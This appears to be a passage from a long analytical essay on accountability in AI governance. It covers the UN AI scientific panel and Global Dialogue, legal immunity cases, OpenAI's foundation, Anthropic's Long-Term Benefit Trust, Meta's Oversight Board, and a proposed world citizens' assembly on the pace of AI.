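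The General Assembly approved the list of 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and the other 72 states did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States called the panel and the conference a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". States had to accept or reject all 40 names together. Ukraine had serious reservations about the Russian member because of his post at a state-owned bank, but it could not reject him alone, so it abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* also records that several delegations regretted the American request for a recorded vote. A recorded vote lets citizens see whether their government supported the appointments, although diplomats prefer unity.

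The panel's members are nationals of 37 countries, including Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and are balanced by sex. But nationality somewhat overstates how well the panel covers the world. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows that the members from Iran, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis work at American universities, the member from Nigeria works in Canada, and the member from Egypt works in Switzerland. People who emigrate may know their home country well and care about it, but they no longer depend on its schools, hospitals or police.

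Four other members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The resolution obliges members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it doesn't require anyone to publish those disclosures. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel's first report contains no individual declarations. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues do not accuse the panel of bias, and one of them belonged to the advisory group that proposed it.

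The panel published that first report in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this wording hides scientific disagreements, which the panel's mandate includes recording. Readers cannot tell who dissented from a finding, or whether members who work for AI companies helped write the passages about those companies.

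Governments have more say over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. This forces them to engage with the findings but also lets them soften the wording. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a similar link for the AI panel, while rich countries firmly opposed it. As a compromise, the panel's co-chairs meet the General Assembly up to twice a year to report on their work and hear governments' views. The General Assembly can also decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the UN's digital agreements in its 2027–28 session.

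In Bovens's terms, the panel therefore answers to a forum that can impose a consequence, though a blunt one. The resolution contains no procedure for dismissing a single member, but general UN rules on experts' conduct apply. *Putting humans at the centre* (Global Issues, 2026) describes the panel as having no power to set rules or enforce standards, and for such a body this is reasonable accountability to states. The missing declarations of interest are a more serious fault, which the panel could fix without asking governments.

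### Two days in Geneva

The conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 attendees from nearly 170 states. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives 163 country delegations, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports just over 3,000 participants. The totals may count different things, such as people who registered and people who came. Guterres said 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. Including them is probably the conference's best achievement so far.

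Only some governments raised human rights in their statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye nor Japan referred to human rights. Silence does not always mean opposition, as Japan signed a European treaty on AI and human rights in 2025. But the pattern fits the worry about unelected governments, since a person whose phone the police search without a warrant needs somebody to raise human rights.

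A bloc's statement can also hide its members' positions. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and had spoken for it at the General Assembly in February. In Geneva, Uruguay's own statement supported human rights, but the group's statement did not mention them. A Uruguayan who read only the group's statement would misunderstand her government's position.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and wrote an 18-page summary. The resolution assigns the drafting to the chairs, and no state has to vote on the text. According to CADE, the summary lists protecting human rights among the recurring themes, but a theme can recur because people keep disagreeing about it. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that campaigners and companies who met in Geneva immediately after the meeting asked for more openness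 about how the agenda and contributions take shape.

At the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of leading negotiations between governments on "common understandings" about AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the conference's main difficulty has the same cause as its legitimacy. Every country takes part on formally equal terms, so agreements tend to include only what all of them can accept. Access to AI technology is the easiest subject because every government wants it. The resolution excludes military AI.

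### A framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown that the UN and Barbados co-hosted, Guterres called for a worldwide framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. He urged countries to develop it within a year, with "independent, credible oversight", according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

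Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy for technology, had said three days earlier that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. The public outline leaves open who would appoint the independent overseers, what they could demand from a company and who could remove them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

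Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that, the day after the summit, the UN chief told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants are. But in those industries a national regulator can ground the aircraft or withdraw the medicine. A non-regulatory framework cannot do that unless national laws give it force.

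In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. The UN advisory group did not recommend an agency in 2024, though it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) calls for a system centred on the UN. The report has contributors from several countries and claims to serve "the Well-being of Humanity", but all the institutions in its writing group are Chinese.

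The IAEA depends on states for both access and enforcement. Its staff can inspect nuclear sites only in countries that have agreed to inspections. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty that required the inspections, and it tested a nuclear bomb three years later. An AI agency would also need consent from the United States and China, which together have 90% of the computing power, according to the scientific panel's estimate. The United States has already voted against a panel that only writes reports.

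In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a less intrusive design, in which an international agency would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. The agency would check whether each country enforced common safety standards, and member states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Anyone with a complaint would deal mainly with a national regulator, which is much easier to sue than an international agency because national courts can usually review its decisions.

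### Suing an international organisation

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010. UN peacekeepers from Nepal had brought it, and sewage from their base had run into a river. The epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people and made about 800,000 ill.

A 1946 treaty on the UN's privileges obliges the organisation to provide some way of settling private claims against it. Its agreement with Haiti promised a claims commission, but the UN and Haiti never set one up. In 2013 the UN refused to consider claims from 5,000 victims, saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters.

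Some victims then sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by breaking its promise to settle claims. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a federal appeals court disagreed, because the treaty makes the UN immune unless it expressly waives immunity, even if it breaks its other promises. Later that year the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised and announced a $400 million programme for Haiti, but donors gave only a small part of the money.

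Immunity serves a good purpose when it protects UN experts from lawsuits over what they say. In the 1990s, companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN expert on the independence of judges, for about $112 million over an interview about business influence on the courts. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune. Members of the AI panel have the same legal status, "experts on mission", so an AI company would have difficulty suing them over a finding it disliked. This protection is much easier to justify than the UN's immunity from claims by people it has made ill.

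When an international body is immune, victims can sometimes sue a country instead. In July 1995, at Srebrenica in Bosnia, Dutch UN peacekeepers made about 350 men leave the compound where they had taken refuge, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. The Dutch courts held that the UN was immune, but in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court found the Netherlands liable for 10% of the relatives' losses, based on its estimate that the men would have had a 10% chance of surviving if they had been allowed to stay.

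Some international organisations have weaker immunity than the UN. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued the lender in Washington, saying the plant had polluted their water and driven away fish. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that an American statute gives such organisations only the immunity that foreign governments now have. Foreign governments can be sued over some commercial activities.

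The villagers still lost, because lower courts decided that their complaint was essentially about events in India, while the exception covers commercial activity in the United States. The ruling also doesn't help victims of the UN, because the UN's immunity comes from the 1946 treaty. The Supreme Court noted that an organisation's founders can write a different level of immunity into its charter. The states that founded an AI agency would therefore decide, when drafting its charter, whether people could sue it.

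### Kadi's route through Europe

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had more success because he challenged a European law instead of the UN. In October 2001, a Security Council committee listed him as a suspected al-Qaeda supporter. Every UN member had to freeze the assets of everyone listed, and the European Union did so by regulation. Kadi had no hearing and did not see the evidence.

The European Court of Justice annulled the regulation in 2008 as far as it applied to Kadi. The judges said they were reviewing only the European regulation, not the UN decision behind it. They found that the regulation breached Kadi's rights to defend himself, to effective review by a court and to his property. They left it in force for three months so the EU could correct the fault. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen, so he sued again. He finally won in 2013,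 but by then the Security Council had taken him off its list.

Most decisions by a world AI agency would reach people through national or European law. If the agency declared a medical model unsafe and the EU banned it, a clinic in Lyon that relied on the model could challenge the ban in court, and the court could ask what evidence supported it. A clinic in a country with weak courts would have no such chance, even if a mistake by the agency did more harm there.

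Governments worried at the time that such rulings would wreck the sanctions, since money flows to whichever country stops freezing it. An AI ban would face the same problem if developers could move a dangerous model to the first country whose court suspended the ban. The delay the European court allowed partly addresses this problem, but the Security Council addressed it better by improving its own procedure.

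### Substitutes for a court

In 2009, under pressure from cases like Kadi's, the Security Council created the post of ombudsperson for its al-Qaeda sanctions list. The Secretary-General appoints this independent official, and anyone on the list can petition her. She collects information from governments, talks to the petitioner and recommends whether to keep the name. Since 2011, her recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or refers the case to the full Security Council. People on most other UN sanctions lists cannot petition her, and she depends on governments to share their secret evidence.

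The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam on the Narmada river in India. Two or more people who say a Bank project harms them can ask the panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own policies. The Bank's board decides whether to approve the investigation and what to do about the findings.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can produce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
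| Suit against the organisation | Someone it has injured | Compensation | Immunity usually blocks it |
| Suit over a national or European law | Someone whom that law harms | Cancellation of the law | The international decision stands |
| Security Council ombudsperson | People on the al-Qaeda list | Removal from the list | No compensation, and most other lists lack it |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people whom a project harms | A public finding | It cannot stop the project or award money |

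*The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), by the law professors Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart, grouped such devices under the name "global administrative law". It argued that much of what international bodies do is administration, because they apply general rules to particular people, companies and countries. National law already controls administrators by requiring openness, a chance to be heard, written reasons and independent review. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart wanted these requirements to apply to global regulators of every kind, including informal networks of national officials and private bodies that write standards.

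Their approach suits AI because it does not depend on a world electorate. It can also make national regulators listen to foreigners. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization faulted the United States for the way it restricted shrimp imports to protect sea turtles. American officials had given the exporting countries no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal. The American order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, had similar defects. But only governments can bring cases at the World Trade Organization, so neither an Indian shrimp fisherman nor Anthropic's customer in Paris could have brought one.

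The Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni objected that good procedure can make unfair rules look respectable. A poor country may get a polite hearing about how a rule applies to it, but only after rich countries have written the rule. This is a good reason to ask who wrote the rules as well as who may complain, but the right to complain still has value. The cholera victims would have been better off with a claims commission, no matter who had drafted its statute.

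### Controls that belong to governments

At the opening of the Geneva conference, Guterres complained of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The UN can supply the consent of governments, which its defenders regard as a substantial control. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification can also involve a direct popular vote. Irish voters rejected European treaties in 2001 and 2008, then approved them in second votes after their government won assurances. A state can also withhold money or leave, as the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

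These controls are real, but a threat to leave is much stronger from some countries than from others. An AI agency without the United States could inspect few of the most advanced models. If Barbados left, AI companies would hardly notice, and their models would still affect Barbadians. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a more practical power. She said at the summit that a buyer of AI must be able to cut off the model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale".

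Parliaments cannot check Guterres's framework through ratification, because it is not a treaty. That is acceptable while the framework only gives advice, but voluntary principles can become mandatory. At the same summit, President Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his own declaration, the Paris Call, before entering a market. A parliament would probably have to pass a law to impose that condition, but it would be voting on principles that 18 leaders and 11 companies had already settled.

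Even where state consent works well, it protects people only if their government chooses to use it for them. Haiti's government had agreed to the peacekeepers and could have insisted on the claims commission. It did not, and the victims could not force it to. Kadi could win in a European court after the Security Council had ignored him because his rights did not depend on any government taking up his case.

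This gap matters more when a body has more power. The scientific panel and the Geneva conference only inform governments, so control by states is probably enough for them. An agency that could enter a data centre or have a model withdrawn would need more checks. Its charter could accept binding arbitration of claims from people it injures, and it could have an ombudsperson whose recommendations take effect unless every member state objects.

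Companies would use such remedies most, since they have the lawyers, and a developer could use them to delay an urgent shutdown. The charter could let emergency orders take effect at once and allow challenges afterwards, with compensation if the agency was wrong. It would also need a free route for ordinary people, like a petition to the ombudsperson.

The outline of Guterres's framework includes none of this. In Bridgetown, an interviewer asked Mottley whether a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and she said yes. As allAfrica describes it, the framework covers safety measures, testing and oversight but gives the bank and its customers no way to claim compensation.

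## Checking boards and trusts set up by AI companies

Some AI companies promise in their founding documents to act for everyone. OpenAI's 2018 charter includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must put another person's interests ahead of her own, and that person can normally take her to court if she doesn't, but humanity cannot take OpenAI to court.

### Acting for people who cannot object

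A company with competent managers can benefit humanity even though people did not appoint those managers and cannot dismiss them. Such a company meets only the first half of Pitkin's definition of representing, which is acting in people's interest and being responsive to them.

People who benefit from a trust can usually enforce it. If a woman leaves money in trust for her grandson, he can demand accounts from the trustee, sue over misspent money and ask a court to replace the trustee. An English judge held in *Armitage v Nurse* (1997) that "If the beneficiaries have no rights enforceable against the trustees there are no trusts."

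Company law gives the public much less. OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' profits, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But under Delaware's statute, the affected people cannot enforce that duty, and only stockholders can sue over the balance. The company must also report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years.

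The right to sue has become cheaper. A stockholder in a private company of this kind needs 2% of the shares, which would cost about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives for Anthropic. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Anthropic (2026) closed its share sale on 20 November at $83 a share, so a stockholder would need about 24,000 shares at that price. Being harmed by the company does not give anyone this right.

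The public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors who want to do good from stockholders who object. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk a bad owner for a public forum, their duty to stockholders would have required them to accept his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public interest and refused, but if they had accepted, no user could have challenged them. Other experts in the same report say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

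### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, but it controls the company through a separate right to appoint all the directors and remove any of them at any time. The foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits.

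OpenAI accepted these terms in agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous and vaguely defined to sue, so American states make their attorney general responsible for enforcing its purpose, in court if necessary. The two attorneys general also secured advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

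The attorneys general of California and Delaware influenced OpenAI even before their agreements with the company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both offices and pressure from civic groups. OpenAI changed course because the two officials had the legal power to obstruct the plan, which a mission statement does not provide.

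Every four years, voters in Delaware and California elect the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's foundation, so the foundation is more directly accountable to voters than the UN's scientific panel is. But the two states together have about 40 million people, or 0.5% of humanity. The foundation's purpose is meant to benefit everyone, yet a translator in Manila who thinks the attorneys general are enforcing it badly can only write to them. The attorneys general may also lack the staff to check a technical judgement about whether a model is safe.

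The foundation is also poorly separated from the company it supervises. At the restructuring, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so dismissing the company's directors would have meant dismissing mostly themselves. The agreements gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. That is an improvement, but two directors cannot outvote the rest, and the foundation's directors choose their own successors.

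### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the design, which they drafted as the company's lawyers. The trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware allows as an exception to the rule that a trust needs beneficiaries. The trustees must pursue Anthropic's mission, but nobody has a beneficiary's rights against them. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

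The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on everything else that stockholders decide, including the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that ordinary holders generally could not affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". Ordinary shareholders therefore have about as little influence over these decisions as people who own no shares.

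Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees have chosen their successors since. The final prospectus for the share sale, from November 2026, keeps that arrangement. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote for one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on this committee, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its control of the board allows an executive to sit on the committee that gets advance notice of new trustees.

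Anthropic's trust had four of its five trustees when the company filed its S-1. They were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. All four are accomplished and made their names at American institutions, and nobody has claimed that the trust resembles the world's population. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

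Even the trust's majority on the board has not always existed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reports that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026 and that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie, so for over four months the trust could not have counted on its own directors to win a vote against management. The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, but nobody outside could make them do so sooner.

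The trust's powers can also be changed. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and stockholders can change the arrangement together, but a large enough majority of stockholders can also do so without the trustees. Morley and colleagues call this a "failsafe" for stockholders, and the majority it requires grows over time. By October 2026, Anthropic's charter contained no provision for this override, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After reading the registration statement, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust. Employees receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters.

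This design is defensible because investors who could replace the trustees might pick people who would put profit first, and no world electorate exists to choose them. Morley and colleagues compare the trustees to a hospital's directors, who also choose their own successors. But a hospital's patients can sue for negligence and complain to a regulator, while the trust's supposed beneficiaries have no comparable claim on the trustees.

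The secrecy is harder to defend. Four days before the registration statement appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, described a trust with enormous influence and undisclosed rules. Publishing the whole agreement would do Anthropic little harm. Outsiders would still have no vote, but they could check exactly how many stockholders it takes to overrule the trustees.

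The trustees can request information from the company, which may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. They also receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they do not manage the company or set its strategy. If the trustees thought a new model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and the model could be released before they succeeded.

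### When Facebook let its users vote

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the public a vote. Facebook, now part of Meta, gave its users one from 2009 to 2012. In February 2009 many users protested against new terms that seemed to give Facebook permanent rights over their photos and messages. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, withdrew the terms and promised users a say in future changes. Under the rules that followed, a proposal that drew more than 7,000 comments went to a vote. The result was binding on the company if at least 30% of active users took part, and advisory if fewer did.

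| Vote | Proposal | Votes cast | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New terms of use | 665,654 | 0.3% | 74% in favour |
| June 2012 | New policy on personal data | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against |
| December 2012 | Changes that included ending the votes | 668,872 | 0.07% | 88% against |

Facebook went ahead with its proposal all three times. By December 2012 it had about a billion users, so a binding result needed some 300 million voters, about 450 times as many as took part. Facebook then abolished the vote without breaking its own rules.

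The company argued that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. This was a fair criticism, because campaigners could reach 7,000 comments by asking people to paste the same text. The vote result was also poor evidence of what a billion people wanted. If users were evenly split, opponents needed to be only about seven times as likely to vote as supporters to produce 88% against, and few contented users had any reason to look for the ballot.

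But those arguments support a better way of asking users, such as a random sample, and Facebook did not replace the vote with one. The 30% threshold also meant that anyone who ignored the ballot or never heard of it counted, in effect, for the company. Requiring 30% of users to approve a change would not have measured users' opinions either, and it would have stopped every change Facebook proposed.

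A company that offered a worldwide vote on AI today would face the same choice, and even more people would never have heard of the question. It would also have to give up the power to abolish the vote, which Facebook kept and used to end its users' right to vote.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook next tried using experts instead of voters. In 2018 Zuckerberg imagined a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" that would make the final judgement about what people may post. The resulting Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020. Its members include former judges, journalists and human rights lawyers from many countries. One of its co-chairs is Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark.

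Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it cannot take the money back, though it can decline to give more. Meta picked the first co-chairs and chose the other original members with them. A committee of the board now selects new members, and the trustees formally appoint them for three-year terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how that member decides cases. Meta needs the board's agreement to amend the board's charter, so it cannot abolish the board's powers as easily as it abolished the user votes.

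Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It may reject the board's advice on policy, but it must reply publicly within 60 days.

Meta has complied with nearly all of the board's rulings on individual posts. In late 2025, the board reported that Meta had carried out, or was reporting progress on, about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. This compares well with the French convention on climate, but the figure includes promises as well as finished work. It also gives translating a rule into another language the same weight as changing how Meta treats politicians.

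The bigger limit on Meta's Oversight Board is that it decides very few of the appeals it receives. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals. It overturned Meta's original decision in roughly nine out of ten of those cases. This suggests that many of the people whose appeals the board never took up had a good case, though Meta's error rate across all appeals may be lower, since the board picks difficult cases.

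Meta's Oversight Board reviews posts on the company's social networks, including fake videos made with AI. Its charter gives it no say over whether Meta releases an AI model.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand reasons from it? | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Anthropic, and large long-term stockholders who go to court | Nobody, though it publishes reasons for its decisions |
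| Whom can it remove? | Any director of OpenAI Group | The four directors it elects | Nobody at Meta |
| Who can remove its members? | Its own board, or a court in a case an attorney general brings | The other trustees, by not renewing a term | The trustees who hold its funds, for misconduct only |
| What can an outsider do? | Complain to an attorney general, who need not act | Nothing formal | Appeal over a post, or comment on a case |

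The Oversight Board has the least power over its company's leaders, but it is the only one of the three bodies with a procedure that ordinary people around the world can start. The foundation and the trust can each change who runs a leading AI company, but neither has to respond to the public.

### The look of a court

Critics think the Oversight Board's legal style gives Meta credit that it hasn't earned. The board hears cases in panels, cites human rights law and treats its earlier decisions as precedents, but unlike a court, it depends on the company it judges for its jurisdiction. *Constitutional Metaphors*, by Josh Cowls and colleagues, argues that comparing the board to a supreme court helped to legitimise Facebook's private power.

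Funding is the weakest part of this criticism, because governments also pay the judges who rule against them. But the American constitution forbids Congress to cut a federal judge's salary, whereas Meta decides whether the board's trust gets another payment. Access to evidence is a more serious problem. When the board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven. Facebook also told the board too little about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. After the Wall Street Journal revealed that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million people, the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, but unlike a court, it could not punish the company for withholding evidence.

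Defenders of Meta's Oversight Board reply that users usually have no other recourse. American courts almost always dismiss suits over removed posts, because federal law and the Constitution protect a platform's choices. The board can give a reasoned decision to a user whose post Facebook deleted in error. This argument is weaker in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act has let users take such disputes to certified independent bodies since 2024. Even there, the board can bind the platform in the few cases it hears, which the certified bodies can't do.

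In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, streamed a speech on Facebook in which he threatened to have his opponents beaten up. Meta's reviewers found that the video broke the company's rules, but Meta left it online because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. His government banned the board's members from the country.

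The board did add a check. Without it, the threat would have stayed online, and no Cambodian court was likely to help the people Hun Sen had threatened. But his audience had already heard the threat, and the board could only recommend the penalty that might have deterred another. Meta complied with the ruling on the video but kept control over the penalty, which mattered more to a powerful user.

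Meta does not have to consult its Oversight Board on its largest decisions. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. The board at first welcomed the news about fact-checking, but in April it criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and for not saying publicly whether it had assessed their effect on human rights. Meta kept the new rules, which had by then been in force for three months.

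An AI company's directors can have strong powers on paper and still be unable to enforce a decision, as happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board owed its duty to humanity, but it backed down under pressure from staff and an investor, many of whom stood to lose money.

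Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt if they replaced directors to stop a profitable model. They would be in a stronger position if they had published their reasons beforehand and an outside body, such as an attorney general or regulator, had the power to back them.

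## A full check of one proposal: a world citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The proposal is meant to give outside backing to people who want to slow an AI company down. Hélène Landemore is the theorist who defends government by lottery in *Open Democracy*. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister and is now its cyber ambassador.

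Both have worked on the idea for years. Landemore, Sorota and Tang made an early case for it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (June 2023). In a passage that Democracy Without Borders published, Landemore and John Tasioulas later suggested that a citizens' assembly should replace OpenAI's appointed directors or serve alongside them. The new proposal places the assembly outside the companies.

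A sudden agreement among rivals prompted the proposal. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked Washington to back an international slowdown.

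### Why willing rivals keep racing

Landemore and Tang think the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because they are racing one another and the United States is racing China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the race between companies.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau that game theorists borrowed. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country gains by racing on. The hunters need reassurance rather than a ruler to force them to stay, and Landemore and Tang say this reassurance requires verification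 and a witness whom every side believes.

A witness could change what the hunters do by making them more confident in each other. Suppose the stag is worth twice as much to each hunter as the hare, and a hunter who waits alone gets nothing. With one partner, waiting is the better bet if the partner is more than 50% likely to stay. With five partners, all five must stay. If each does so independently with probability *p*, waiting is better only when *p*⁵ is above 0.5, which means *p* must be above 87%. If hunters are 80% confident in each partner, the chance that all five stay is 33%, so everyone chases hares. If a witness raised that confidence to 90%, the chance would be 59%, and everyone would wait.

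This assumes that the players prefer a joint slowdown (the stag) to winning the race. President Trump seems not to. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him answering calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI, wins." A leader who believes that would treat proof of a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by racing whatever the other does, and a witness to the other side's restraint could not change that.

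The game a government is in depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose it values a shared slowdown at 60% of outright victory, and a slowdown removes the danger. If a catastrophe would cancel the gains from victory, the government should prefer the slowdown only when racing carries more than a 40% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cause a loss three times as large as the gain, the threshold drops to 10%. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the odds of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A government that thinks the chance is 1% would prefer to slow down only if it counted the loss as more than 39 times the gain. Landemore and Tang are right about the game if governments share their fears, but the people who most need convincing do not share them.

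Tang's own article, published eight days before the joint one, relies less on reassurance. Tang writes that whoever stops first under a voluntary pledge lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, and that breaking the deadlock "takes shared rules". Tang's example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty had a way of checking compliance, and it also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them.

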